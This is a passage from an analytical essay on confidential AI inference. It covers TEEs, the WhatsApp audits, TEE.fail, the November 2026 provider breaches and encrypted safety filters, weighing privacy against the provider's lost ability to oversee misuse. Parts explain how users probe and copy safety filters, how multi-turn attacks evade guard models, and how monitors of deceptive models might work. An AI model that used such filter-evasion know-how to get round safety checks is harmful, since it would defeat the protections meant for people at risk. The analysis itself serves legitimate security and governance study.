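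Being unable to read conversations also affects training, because providers use real conversations to find the odd phrasings and new tricks that their filters miss. Christakis and Swire expect Meta to make do with public text, licensed and synthetic data, and the chats that users report. They also mention federated learning, in which devices compute improvements locally and send back only combined results, but they call this speculative. Like every provider, Meta can also test its filters with its own prompts, but these are a poor substitute for real misuse because they contain only the tricks that the testers thought of.

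Meta's own product writes half of each conversation, and Meta cannot inspect what it wrote. Christakis and Swire point out that messaging services have never faced quite this situation. They conclude that outside scrutiny will have to move to the design of the filters, since nobody can review individual chats afterwards. This seems right, but that scrutiny would depend heavily on Meta's private models and thresholds, the parts of the system that outside researchers cannot examine.

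Some of these losses come from Meta's choice to run a service that keeps no history, rather than from the sealed hardware. A TEE could keep an encrypted history that only approved software could open. In an earlier proposal, Christakis allowed for a chatbot that stores memories of its users inside the sealed environment and shares nothing with the rest of the company. A detector could read the same history and connect the intruder's sessions. But this would create a lasting store of private conversations that thieves or courts could try to obtain.

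A provider can also have trouble seeing patterns across interactions without a TEE. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the company's existing safety systems for zero-retention customers evaluated each interaction individually.

### What other sealed systems let out

A TEE enforces whatever rules its software contains. A provider could run a program inside one that copied every prompt to an abuse log, and remote attestation would still certify that program. So even when a company uses sealed hardware, what its staff can learn depends on what data the code sends out.

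Later systems follow the design of Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which was announced in June 2024 and handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Launches Private Processing* (2025) notes that Apple's system resembles Meta's in sending requests through an Oblivious HTTP relay and processing them in an isolated environment. It also notes that Apple released a research version in late 2024 so that outsiders could test its claims. At the announcement, Apple said that its servers would have no general-purpose logging and that only logs and measurements specified in advance could leave them. That rule already allows an internal filter to block an answer, but a filter that alerts Apple's staff would need its own approved way to send data out.

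At its developer conference in June 2026, Apple announced new Siri features that run on Private Cloud Compute and use a custom model derived from Google's Gemini, according to GonioAI's *OpenAI files confidential S-1, lays out 'benefit everyone' pitch* (2026), a news digest. Using a Google-derived model doesn't in itself give Google access to anything, because a trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers that Apple can run on sealed machines without sending prompts back to Google. But more capable models can also help with more serious misuse, so what the filters inside those machines can do matters more than it did when Apple's cloud mostly edited emails.

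Google announced its own version, Private AI Compute, in November 2025, and uses it to run Gemini models for features on its phones. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists Apple's, Google's and Meta's systems as the ones already in production. It argues that none of them offers a true guarantee like that of end-to-end encryption, because users still have to trust the hardware maker, the outside network operators and the abuse monitoring, among others. Abuse-monitoring software has to read everything to work, and if it is also allowed to send messages out, a mistake in it could release what the hardware was protecting.

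Anthropic's 2025 paper with the security firm Pattern Labs, on confidential inference with trusted virtual machines, is as much about protecting the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy the model) as about protecting customers' data. A company could adopt a design like this to guard against theft and still monitor customers as before. Anthropic could do so and still follow its 30-day retention rule, since the approved software inside the TEE could write to the log that the rule requires.

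Confer is an independent chatbot that also uses sealed hardware. Moxie Marlinspike, who built the encrypted messenger Signal, runs it and says that only users can read their chats. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he objects to the usual approach, in which providers score everything users do for "badness" and send the worst of it to human reviewers. He would monitor the models instead of the users. Laboratories would train narrow models to recognise one kind of bad behaviour each, and use them to check the general ones.

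This could suit a sealed service well. For example, an alert that a model had started to deceive its users could leave the TEE without naming any of them, and the provider could then retrain the model. But this addresses the model's misbehavior rather than the user's. Both the man with the plan for Friday and the intruder may be talking to a well-behaved chatbot. In the intruder's case, the model may only be giving sensible answers to ordinary administration questions, and the danger lies in what the intruder does with them. Marlinspike might reply that catching such people was never the provider's job. That position is coherent, but taking it means accepting the loss of oversight.

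OpenAI appears to want safety alerts to be able to leave the sealed hardware. In late November 2026 it began testing Private Inference, which protects business customers' prompts and answers while the model is processing them. The Russian-language article *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* describes a closed alpha test that runs the computation in isolated hardware for a small group of companies, with no date for a wider launch. OpenAI pairs Private Inference with Private Safety Processing, an automatic review system that gives OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert.

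OpenAI's plans go beyond business customers. The tasks in its job advertisement *Software Engineer, Private Computing* include private inference and storage for ChatGPT, the API and future consumer devices, as well as connecting this work to the company's safety systems. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome, the project's leader, named only as Shekar, called the test a first step towards "private intelligence" for everyone and said OpenAI was acquiring more confidential computing capacity.

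If OpenAI joins the two halves, its filters could send out a short alert as well as refuse requests. Meta's filters in Incognito Chat can only refuse, and this is the difference that matters most for oversight. With a store of past requests that only approved software can open, OpenAI's filters might also detect the intruder's small steps over several weeks. Customers would want proof that nothing except that alert leaves the sealed hardware. Remote attestation could provide it if OpenAI published the code and let customers check its fingerprint. ITHome reported that, as of late November, OpenAI had not disclosed how Private Inference works.

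## Whether sealed hardware keeps its promise

When it introduced Private Processing, Meta promised that only a user and the people they talk to could access their personal messages. Keeping that promise with a TEE depends on several companies doing their jobs properly and on a large amount of software containing no serious mistakes.

The promise depends first on the chip maker. AMD's processor signs the statement the phone uses to check which code is running, and its circuits have to keep everyone else out of the protected memory. Anyone who extracts the signing key from a chip can produce a valid statement for a machine that isn't sealed. Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEEs separate the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it. The company that runs the chip still has physical access to it.

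The user also has to trust the code inside the TEE, because a mistake there may let an outsider take over a program that can read the conversation. Attestation doesn't help much with this, since a flawed program still has the expected fingerprint.

Someone also has to turn the source code into the program that the chip fingerprints, sign it and enter it in the public log. A dishonest engineer could add something to the program during this process, and outsiders would struggle to notice unless they could repeat the build. Meta also writes the WhatsApp app, which does all the checking on the phone, and the app's source code isn't public.

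Fastly, which runs the relay, and Cloudflare, which keeps the log, could both help Meta cheat. In *Security and Privacy Assessment*, a review that Meta commissioned from the security firm NCC Group, Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) point out that both companies have contracts with Meta but none with WhatsApp's users. Their main reason not to collude is the damage to their reputation if they were caught.

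Finally, the provider has to be honest and careful about its settings. Developers can often run a sealed system in a test mode that skips some of the protection, so a company may truthfully say it uses TEEs while running them in a way that protects nobody.

### Two audits of WhatsApp's system

Meta had two security firms examine Private Processing before launch. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) records twelve weeks of effort and 28 issues, 8 of high severity, 4 medium, 4 low and 12 informational. According to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp Private Inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026), six consultants reviewed the design, infrastructure and code.

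Some of the issues came from data that the chip's fingerprint didn't cover. Meta's system loaded some configuration files after the chip had taken the fingerprint. A malicious insider could have used those files to run extra code that copied every message, and the phone would still have received a valid statement. The fingerprint also left out the tables that describe a computer's hardware to its operating system, so a false table could have given an imaginary device access to protected memory. The system also relied on the firmware's own report of which security updates it had, although researchers had already extracted keys from older versions.

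Trail of Bits reports that Meta fully fixed 16 issues before launch and partly fixed 4. Meta chose not to fix the other 8, all low-severity or informational, and gave a reason for each. CyberInsider's statement that Meta addressed every issue is therefore correct only if explaining why an issue was left unfixed counts as addressing it. Christakis and Swire write that Meta had fixed all 8 high-severity issues before the system went into production.

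NCC Group spent 115 person-days in the first half of 2025 reviewing one feature, the tool that summarises unread messages. Its consultants mostly read source code, and they reported 21 findings. The host machine could have given the TEE extra network connections, through which private data might have leaked. Phones would also have accepted an old version of the sealed software indefinitely, even after someone had found security flaws in it. Meta itself supplied the keys for the relay's encryption, so it could have undermined particular users' anonymity by sending them special keys. Meta fixed these three problems and 13 others. It left one low-risk finding open because of planned development and accepted the risk of the remaining four.

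Christakis and Swire conclude that the audits show the architecture is real and that specialists have examined its main weak points, but don't prove the system unbreakable. That seems fair for what the auditors examined. Bakos Lang and colleagues excluded the outside companies' services and the many software libraries that Meta's code depends on, and they warned that the code might change before launch. Both reviews also came before Incognito Chat, so they covered its foundations but not the chat mode itself.

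Both teams found that phones didn't properly check the firmware version. It would be useful to know how much the rest of their lists overlap, because if the teams found mostly different flaws, there are probably others that neither found.

Trail of Bits attributed the problems to gaps in how Meta had built and deployed the system, not to fundamental flaws in TEEs. It expected other companies to make similar mistakes.

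### Attacks on the chips

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the hardware that requires physical access to the server. The attacker places a small device between the processor and its memory and records the encrypted data passing between them. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* explains that the same plaintext always produced the same ciphertext, so the researchers could gradually match one to the other and reconstruct secret keys.

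Those include the keys that sign attestation statements. According to SecurityWeek's *Cloud Security*, an attacker could also use these keys to compromise Nvidia's protection for graphics processors, which do most of the computation in confidential inference. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a press report from the time, calls the attack cheap and simple.

AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it had no plans for a fix, because its protection was never meant to cover physical attacks. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), as it had after two earlier attacks of this kind on servers with an older type of memory. Nvidia acknowledged the problem and was reportedly preparing a statement.

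The chip makers are entitled to say what their products cover, but the exclusion is awkward for Meta. One of the assurances Meta asked NCC Group to evaluate was that user data would stay inaccessible even to people with physical access to the machines, a protection AMD does not offer.

NCC Group considered physical attacks improbable because they need special tools, expertise, time and perhaps luck. Its conclusion also assumed that phones would accept only machines on a list of those Meta owns. Trail of Bits reports that Meta added controls over which processors to trust and published the identities of its authorised machines in an outside log. This should stop someone who buys a similar server, extracts its key at home and poses as Meta. It protects less against someone who gets the device into Meta's data centre, where the machines are on the list. Meta still has to keep such people out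 of the building, although the relay would make it hard for them to pick out one user's chats.

Some attacks on TEEs don't need physical access. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, machines vulnerable to flaws from 2022 continued to pass attestation for months. A phone that relies on attestation therefore also depends on the chip maker to withdraw approval promptly when someone finds a flaw.

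### Three services in November 2026

The breaches that came to light in November 2026 were much less exotic. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* describes the experiment that began to reveal them, led by HD Moore of the security firm Dragos. Starting in July, his team sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing fake passwords and unique web links. Each secret existed in only one prompt, so any attempt to use it meant someone had seen that prompt. At least three hosting companies had exposed data.

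OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many AI hosts, then removed three providers. Accounts differ on which ones. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* names Together AI, Phala and Novita, while Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, cautiously names AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has identified them. Phala has itself disclosed a breach, which matters here because it sells only TEE-based inference.

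An attacker compromised a Phala server on 21 and 22 October and may have kept access until 8 November. The server was handling requests for a DeepSeek model that Phala advertises as running in a TEE, with attestation evidence customers can check (*DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, 2026). Miller reports that the server was in a developer bypass mode, and that the attack also depended on a breach of Phala's monitoring dashboard, outside the TEE. He thinks the TEE should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. A developer, Steve Phillips, had already reported that Phala's live traffic was passing through software left in bypass mode.

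NEAR AI did use its TEE, but the software inside had a flaw. Miller writes that NEAR AI had never set the password that should protect the administrative controls in SGLang, the open-source program that runs its models. A bug in the company's own proxy let an outsider reach those controls. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) reports that the attacker could have watched requests on one server on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. The attacker also downloaded the account details of about 100 users and reached 18 AI agents and their chat histories on an older system outside the TEE. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had opened stored private chats.

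Before the breach, when NEAR AI announced a partnership with the AI service Venice, it said that nobody could see users' data, not even the company running the infrastructure. After the breach, it explained that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host machine, but not from a vulnerability in the software running inside the protected environment. The second description is more accurate, and customers would have benefited from having it before the breach.

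Venice's case involves a reported flaw, not a known theft. Its encrypted mode passes prompts to sealed machines run by others, which return the answer encrypted with a key the user supplies. That key travels outside the encrypted part of the request, in a field that Venice's server rewrites every time. A researcher known as KTibow pointed out that an insider, or anyone who broke into the server, could substitute their own key and read the answers. KTibow later argued that the weakness could also expose the rest of the conversation.

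| Case | Where the fault was | Did the chip's protection fail? | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Memory encryption in the hardware | Yes, against someone with physical access | Researchers extracted keys |
| WhatsApp before launch | Software and configuration around the TEE | No, but an attacker could have got around it | Auditors found the faults first |
| Phala | Developer bypass mode and an exposed dashboard | No, the server was bypassing it | An attacker compromised the server |
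| NEAR AI | Flawed software inside the TEE, and a missing password | No | An attacker could watch live requests |
| Venice | The key for answers travelled outside the encryption | No | KTibow reported the flaw |

Better chips would not have prevented either of the November breaches, so ordinary software security seems to be the more urgent problem for now. However, a physical attack that only records traffic might be harder to notice, so the absence of known cases isn't strong evidence that nobody has tried one.

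Public code didn't prevent these failures either. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller himself, had missed the Venice flaw. The app maker teemoon had reviewed every version of NEAR AI's software since July and noted in August that the administrative controls needed no password, but it missed the two bugs that made this dangerous. Miller says that the software underneath these services has had only one professional audit, in 2025, and that no provider he knows of pays outsiders to report flaws in it. WhatsApp's two audits make it one of the better-examined systems of this kind.

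### The dispute over what TEEs settle

In September 2026, two months before these incidents, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, published a critique of TEEs in messaging, *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026). Portnoy and Klosowski argue that people expect an encrypted messenger to give them a mathematical guarantee that the company carrying a message can't read it, and that AI features make that guarantee less clear when they send the message to a company's server. They are less worried about features that run entirely on the phone, and they don't accept that doing the server's work inside a TEE resolves the conflict.

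dkg, in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, makes a similar case more bluntly. He considers confidential computing a shaky foundation, especially when the adversary is as powerful as Meta, and says that anyone who wants AI in their chats should start by running it locally. TEE.fail supports part of this objection, since the operator is the party with the easiest physical access to the machines.

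Christakis and Swire have the best reply. They accept that Meta's system requires trust that encrypted messaging between two people doesn't. But they call it "operator-blind processing" and compare it with ordinary chatbots. It is a real improvement on those, because their operators can read everything and have only promised not to misuse what they read.

Much of this disagreement comes from different starting points. Meta could already read questions to its chatbot, so moving them into a TEE can only make them more private. A friend's WhatsApp message is at first readable only on two phones, so sending it to a TEE for a summary adds a place where it could leak. EFF holds that AI features must not reduce a conversation's existing security, and the summary tool does reduce it, at least slightly. The same will apply to Side Chat, Meta's announced feature for getting the AI's help during a conversation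 with other people.

Optimists reply that the technology will mature. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, an essay from the research group Flashbots, notes that even Signal uses TEEs to help people find their contacts. Software faults like NEAR AI's should become rarer as more people look for them. Progress is less certain on physical attacks, which AMD and Intel still treat as outside their responsibility.

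### Why a leak is no substitute for monitoring

A leak in a TEE is unlikely to restore the provider's oversight, because it helps whoever finds it, and that probably won't be the provider's safety team. If the man with the plan for Friday had used the compromised NEAR AI server on 8 November, a criminal might have read his message, but nobody looking for threats would have, so his former business partner would have been no safer.

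A leak can also cause the misuse that monitoring is meant to catch. In the Dragos experiment, thieves tested some of the planted Amazon cloud keys within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. The intruder with the stolen login could have taken it from a leaked prompt into which the employee had pasted a password.

A provider could hardly rely on a flaw in its system to monitor conversations. It would see only the requests the flaw exposed, and the next software update might fix the flaw. Acting on anything it found would also reveal that its privacy promise was false.

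A secret exception built for monitoring would be more dependable, but it would also attract attackers. Phala's bypass mode was meant for developers, and Venice's server routinely rewrote the key field when handling requests. Both worked like back doors, whether or not the companies intended them to. An exception that deliberately copied suspicious chats to the provider would be a more valuable target, and an attacker who took it over would have the same access as the safety team. This would be true whether the provider added it voluntarily or under a government order.

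By contrast, auditors can examine what triggers an openly declared safety alert, what it contains and where it goes, if the code that sends it is part of the fingerprinted software. The alert still creates a path out of the TEE, so it needs at least as much scrutiny as the rest of the system. But a message limited to a category and a severity gives a thief much less than a copy of the chat. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* finds the case for using TEEs in monitoring compelling despite their known problems. The institute is interested in monitoring AI development under possible international treaties, where the people being inspected may control the hardware and have a strong incentive to tamper with it.

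### Whether outsiders can check the filters

If the TEE works perfectly, the safety of a service like Incognito Chat depends on filters that nobody can watch in use. Outsiders might reasonably ask whether those filters run at all.

NCC Group, which is independent of Meta, confirmed that WhatsApp's summary feature included a filter in the version it reviewed. Bakos Lang and colleagues describe this filter as a second model, the Output Guard, which runs in its own TEE and checks whether a summary meets Meta's standards. NCC Group reviewed the Output Guard's instructions and the orchestrator, which passes work to both models. The review assessed security and privacy and did not measure how many harmful summaries the filter caught. Incognito Chat is a different product, so the finding may not apply to it.

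Cloudflare's log also contains fingerprints of the instructions that Meta gives its models. These can reveal that Meta changed the instructions between two dates, but not whether it made them stricter or looser. If Meta published the instructions, anyone could compare them with the fingerprints.

Test prompts have a different limitation, which is that the tester usually can't tell whether a refusal came from a separate filter or from the main model's own training. If Meta released a version with the filter switched off, the main model would still refuse many obvious requests, and outsiders might see only a new fingerprint in the log.

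To rule this out, reviewers would have to read the orchestrator's code and confirm that no answer can reach the user without passing the filter. They would then have to build the program themselves and confirm that its fingerprint matches the one phones accept. NCC Group recommends open code and repeatable builds for every component. Trail of Bits says Meta has made progress on repeatable builds but full reproducibility remains difficult.

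Even that would prove only that a filter runs. Judging how well it works requires access to the filter, but if Meta published it, attackers could practise on their own copy until something got through. Meta could instead give the filter to a few outside testers under a confidentiality agreement and let them publish its error rates and the fingerprint of the version they tested. Users could then confirm that the same version was checking their chats.

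## Checking text that the provider never decrypts

Even with a TEE, a machine in the provider's building decrypts the text. Cryptographers have been working on a stricter arrangement in which none of the provider's machines ever holds plaintext, and privacy depends on hard mathematical problems instead of a sealed chip. It uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on ciphertext without the key. A small safety filter can already run this way in a fraction of a second, but a language model takes minutes or hours to produce a single word. Even with faster computers, the filter's verdict would still be encrypted, and by default only the user could read it.

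### A score computed on ciphertext

Imagine a crude filter that counts three things in a message: words about violence, words that suggest fiction, and names of weapons. The message from the man with the plan for Friday has two violent words, one word that might belong in a story and no weapon, so the filter's input is x = (2, 1, 0). The provider has chosen the weights w = (3, −1, 4) and an offset of −2, and it flags any message that scores above 0. The man's message scores

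(3 × 2) + (−1 × 1) + (4 × 0) − 2 = 3

so the filter flags it.

To run the same filter under homomorphic encryption, the man's phone encrypts the three counts with his key and sends only the ciphertexts. Here [2] means a ciphertext that hides the number 2. The provider multiplies [2] by 3, [1] by −1 and [0] by 4, which gives [6], [−1] and [0]. It adds these together, subtracts 2 and gets [3]. It does all this without needing the key or learning the man's counts or score.

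*Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (Avitan, Baruch and colleagues, 2025) states formally that decrypting the sum or product of two ciphertexts yields the sum or product of the original numbers, plus a small error. The phone also adds fresh randomness each time it encrypts, so [2] looks different in every message. The memory encryption that the TEE.fail researchers attacked did not add fresh randomness.

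Real schemes have two limits that make large computations slow. The server can perform only a certain number of successive multiplications on a ciphertext before it has to refresh the ciphertext through bootstrapping, which takes far longer than any other operation. Most schemes can also only add and multiply, so even checking whether a score is above 0 requires a long approximation using those two operations. It is easier to leave that comparison to whoever decrypts the score.

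### Who decrypts the verdict

The provider now holds the encrypted score, [3], and only the man has the key. His phone can decrypt the score and show that the filter flagged him, but the provider cannot see the result. The provider could ask him to report the decrypted score, but a man planning an assault has good reason to lie and report −3. He could also cheat earlier by having his phone encrypt (0, 0, 0) instead of the true counts.

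Seeing the verdict also helps him study the filter. If his phone receives raw scores, he can copy the filter exactly by testing four made-up inputs. The input (0, 0, 0) scores −2, which is the offset, and (1, 0, 0) scores 1, so the first weight must be 3. He can find the other two weights in the same way from (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If he sees only "flagged" or "passed", copying the filter takes longer, but he can still reword a message until it passes. *SoK*, a 2023 survey of moderation in encrypted services by Scheffler and Mayer, includes this limit in its definition of a filter whose details stay secret. Under that definition, a user may still learn how the filter responds to any content he submits.

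They also separate systems by who learns the result. Under what they call full client privacy, the service learns nothing new, as with the encrypted toy filter. Under partial client privacy, the service may learn about flagged messages but nothing about the rest. Nearly all the spam and malware filters in their survey offer full client privacy. This works because the user wants the protection and will act on the warning. It doesn't work in the man's case because the person who needs the warning is his former business partner.

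Giving the provider the verdict creates a new risk, because the provider also writes the filter. If it changed the weights to (0, 0, 1) and dropped the offset, the same system would reveal whether a message names a weapon. By changing the weights with each request, it could work out the message piece by piece. Scheffler and Mayer warn that an arbitrary or corrupted definition of "problematic" content could leave users with no effective encryption at all. A provider that wants the verdict would therefore have to commit to one filter in advance, perhaps in a public log of fingerprints like the one Cloudflare keeps for Meta.

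### Computing one bit together

Secure multi-party computation allows several computers to calculate a result together while each sees only meaningless fragments of the input. The man's phone could split (2, 1, 0) into two random-looking shares that add up to the original, (7, −4, 2) for one server and (−5, 5, −2) for another. The first server applies the weights to its share and gets 33, and the second gets −28. The total is 5, or 3 after the offset. Adding the results directly would reveal this score, so the servers run another joint procedure that tells the provider only whether the score is above 0.

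The two servers have to belong to organisations that don't collude, because anyone with both shares can add them up. The phone could replace one server, but then it has to stay online and do much of the computation. According to *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), the standing drawbacks of this approach are that either the computers exchange a great deal of data or the user has to trust an outside party.

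This can be practical for small filters. Among the systems in Scheffler and Mayer's survey that run a classifier with this kind of cryptography, one spam filter for messages took 0.35 seconds, but another filter, for spam and extremist content, took 1,147 seconds.

The provider can be sure that the filter and the model received the same text only if the model runs on the same shares as the filter, so the whole model has to be part of the slow computation. If the model runs separately, a user can send harmless text to the filter and a harmful request to the model.

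Probing is easier to prevent here because the user doesn't have to see the bit. If the provider recorded it silently and answered as usual, he would learn nothing from the response. But if the provider refused immediately, he would know he had been flagged and could try again.

### Splitting the key

The provider could also keep the homomorphic filter and change who can open the result. Suppose that the man's phone and an independent organisation each hold half of the decryption key, and that opening any ciphertext takes both halves. Each applies its half to [3], and the provider combines the two results to read the verdict. The organisation can't read his messages alone, and neither can the provider. (If a government held the second half, this would become a form of key escrow.)

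The man could refuse to use his half on a verdict he expects to be bad, so the provider would have to hold back its answer until he cooperates. The organisation also needs to check what it is helping to decrypt, because a dishonest provider could submit [2], one of the man's own counts, as the verdict. Nobody can tell the two apart by looking at the ciphertext. The organisation could repeat the provider's calculation and compare the results, but this is impractical for a calculation much larger than this three-number example, such as running a large model.

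If the model runs on the same ciphertexts as the filter, the provider knows that both received the same text. Decrypting the answer then also requires both halves of the key, so the organisation could refuse to help unless the message had passed the filter. The man could still probe the filter by seeing which messages get answers, but the organisation would notice if a user failed fifty times in an hour. The provider of a purely homomorphic service can't see these failures. No AI provider appears to have built a chatbot this way.

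### Proving that the text passed

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the man's phone would run the filter and prove that the text inside the ciphertext scores 0 or less. A user whose message passes can always produce the proof, and practically nobody can fake one for a message that fails. The man's message scores 3, so his phone can't produce a proof, and the provider can refuse to process the ciphertext.

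*A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) describes how the owner of some data can prove what a model predicts from it without exposing the data. For a safety check, the proof has to cover every step from the text to the score. If it covered only the arithmetic on word counts, the user's phone could miscount the violent words and still produce a valid proof that the false counts pass. The proof also has to refer to the exact ciphertext that the model will process, so that the provider knows the check was run on the same message.

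The weakness of this method is that the man can probe the filter on his own phone, testing as many rewordings as he likes without the provider knowing. The phone needs its own copy of the filter to produce the proof, much as it would with client-side scanning.

In current research, it is mostly the provider that proves something to the user, not the reverse. *NanoZK* (2026) aims to show customers that a company ran the model it advertised rather than a cheaper one. *FlashProve-Next* (November 2026) designs such proofs for commercial services and generates them in the background so that they never delay an answer. A safety check would need the proof before the answer. *FlashProve-Next* also requires that nobody can learn whether a proof is possible for a given response, since that might reveal the company's secrets. In a safety check, the provider would want to know whether a proof is possible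 for the user's message.

### Releasing the answer only after a pass

Min, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HE-Guardrail*, built a system in which the provider enforces the verdict without learning it. The server runs the filter on the encrypted request and calculates an encrypted switch, g, which is 1 if the request passes and 0 if it fails. It then sends back

g × (the model's answer) + (1 − g) × (a standard refusal)

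still in encrypted form. If g is 1, the second part vanishes and the user decrypts the answer. If g is 0, he decrypts "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request."

The approximation may give a g of 0.01 instead of 0, which leaves a faint trace of the forbidden answer in the encrypted refusal. A determined user could recover the answer from that trace. The server therefore adds random noise that grows as g approaches 0, enough to hide the trace without changing the refusal.

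In this design, the server takes the input for both the filter and the model from the same encrypted request, which gives the provider good evidence that the filter checked what the model processed. But Min and colleagues assume that users follow the encryption protocol, even when their prompts are malicious.

They tested the system with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion parameters, on 2,215 attack prompts and conversations. The encrypted filters made the same decisions as the unencrypted versions in 99.7% of cases, but the filters were weak. Averaged over six kinds of attack, the model gave harmful answers 11.0% of the time without a filter and 7.1% of the time with Llama Guard, the best of the three. The other two barely helped. All three let through at least 98.5% of the attacks that built up over several messages, which is the method the intruder with the stolen login uses.

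The filter added no delay in these tests because generating the encrypted answer was slow and the filter always finished first. But running Llama Guard separately required about 140 GiB of extra memory on a second graphics processor.

The man can see a refusal, so he can keep rewording his request. On an ordinary service, a long run of refusals might bring in a human reviewer. Here, as in Meta's Incognito Chat, the filter can refuse a request but can't report it, so the provider doesn't know about any of the refusals. Min and colleagues acknowledge that human moderation is unavailable as a fallback.

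Even if a provider received the verdicts, it might not know what to do with them. Llama Guard rejected 11 of 805 ordinary, harmless prompts. At that rate, a million harmless prompts would produce about 13,700 false alarms, and a provider that can't read the prompts has no good way to tell these from real threats.

### An encrypted auditor for AI agents

In October 2026, Luo, Ma and colleagues at Beijing Jiaotong University applied homomorphic encryption to a narrower task, where it is far more practical. Their paper, *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, considers AI agents, which act for a user by calling tools such as email or a file system. A company might hire an outside auditor to check each action before the agent takes it. In the paper's example, an agent may read internal price lists but may send a customer only the public quotation. To judge whether an email breaks that rule,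 the auditor would normally have to see the internal prices and the customer's name.

The SealCall system puts a trusted program called the controller on the user's side. Before the agent acts, the controller collects the user's instruction, the proposed action and the relevant history. It converts them into a list of numbers (256 in the timed version), encrypts the list and sends it to the auditor. The auditor's server measures how similar the encrypted list is to encrypted examples of unsafe actions, much as the toy filter multiplies counts by weights. The controller decrypts the similarity scores and blocks the action if the highest score exceeds a threshold.

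The controller also records the exact action it submitted and releases only that one. If the agent changes the recipient after the check, the controller requires a new check.

SealCall reached an F1 score of 0.840 on 1,252 actions from public tests of AI agents. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of unsafe actions a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. At that setting, SealCall also blocked 11.2% of the safe actions. Encryption did not change the decision in any of the 760 comparisons.

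The similarity calculation took 0.176 seconds under encryption and about 19 millionths of a second without it, so encryption made it roughly 9,000 times slower. That is still quick enough for an agent sending an email. A check took about two thirds of a second including the preparation on the user's side, not counting network delay.

The accuracy figures deserve more caution than the timing. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored 0.913 on the same data and ran faster under encryption. The researchers then built 80 scenarios, each with four cases in which the action stayed the same but the user's permission changed. SealCall didn't get all four cases right in any scenario. The audit was meant to check whether the user had allowed a particular action, but SealCall seems to have learned only what unsafe actions usually look like.

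In SealCall, the user's side decrypts the verdict, and the auditor never learns it. Like any alert that goes only to the customer, the verdict could help an employer dealing with a stolen login but not the man's former business partner. The controller's owner can also extract the auditor's examples by submitting made-up inputs, as with the toy filter. Luo and colleagues accept this because they trust the controller. They also trust the auditor to calculate the score honestly, since a malicious one could return a properly encrypted false score.

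### The cost of generating text

SealCall's auditor compares short lists of numbers. A chatbot's provider also has to run the model, which generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (Rho, Seo and colleagues, October 2025) still described this generation step as a little-studied obstacle.

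Choosing a token is hard under encryption. The model scores every token in its vocabulary, sometimes 150,000 of them, and has to find the highest score. Comparing scores in pairs and keeping the higher of each takes about 17 rounds of slow, approximate comparisons. CutMax, a method by Avitan and colleagues, avoids comparisons. It rescales the scores to average 1, then raises each to an odd power. With a power of 11, a score of 1.5 becomes about 86, while a score of 0.5 shrinks to 0.0005. After three or four rounds, all scores but the highest are negligible. This made token selection 24 to 35 times faster than earlier methods.

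*Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) uses CutMax in what it presents as the first system to run the entire process on a graphics processor without the user's help. The server selects each token without knowing which one it chose and feeds it back into the model, still encrypted, so the user can go offline after sending the prompt. In earlier systems, the user's device had to decrypt the scores, pick each token and send it back.

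They ran GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, on one Nvidia H100. Processing the prompt took 4,630 seconds, and each new token took another 544 seconds. A 32-token answer to a 32-token prompt would take about six hours, and a longer exchange would exceed the H100's memory. They replaced the model's trained parameters with random numbers, which doesn't affect the speed but means the runs didn't produce useful text.

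Yu and colleagues report a much faster 1.61 minutes per token for Llama-3-8B, a much larger model, on an older Nvidia A100. They calculated this by adding up measurements of the model's parts, and their system doesn't choose the tokens under encryption. That explains little of the difference, since Kanpak and Unat found that leaving the choice to the user saved only 2.2% of the server's time. The two teams also arrange the numbers inside their ciphertexts differently, which probably matters more.

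For comparison, a GPU running an ordinary model has to read all the model's parameters from memory once per token. Llama-3-8B takes up about 16 gigabytes and an A100 reads about two terabytes per second, so a token takes roughly a hundredth of a second.

| Model | Parameters | Time per token under encryption | Ordinary time per token (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Kanpak and Unat | 124 million | 544 seconds, measured | Under 0.01 seconds |
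| Llama-3-8B, Yu and colleagues | 8 billion | 97 seconds, added up from measured parts | 0.01 seconds |
| Llama-3-8B, Kanpak and Unat | 8 billion | At least 26 minutes, projected | 0.01 seconds |
| Llama-3-70B, Kanpak and Unat | 70 billion | At least 1.6 hours, projected | Under 0.1 seconds on several processors |

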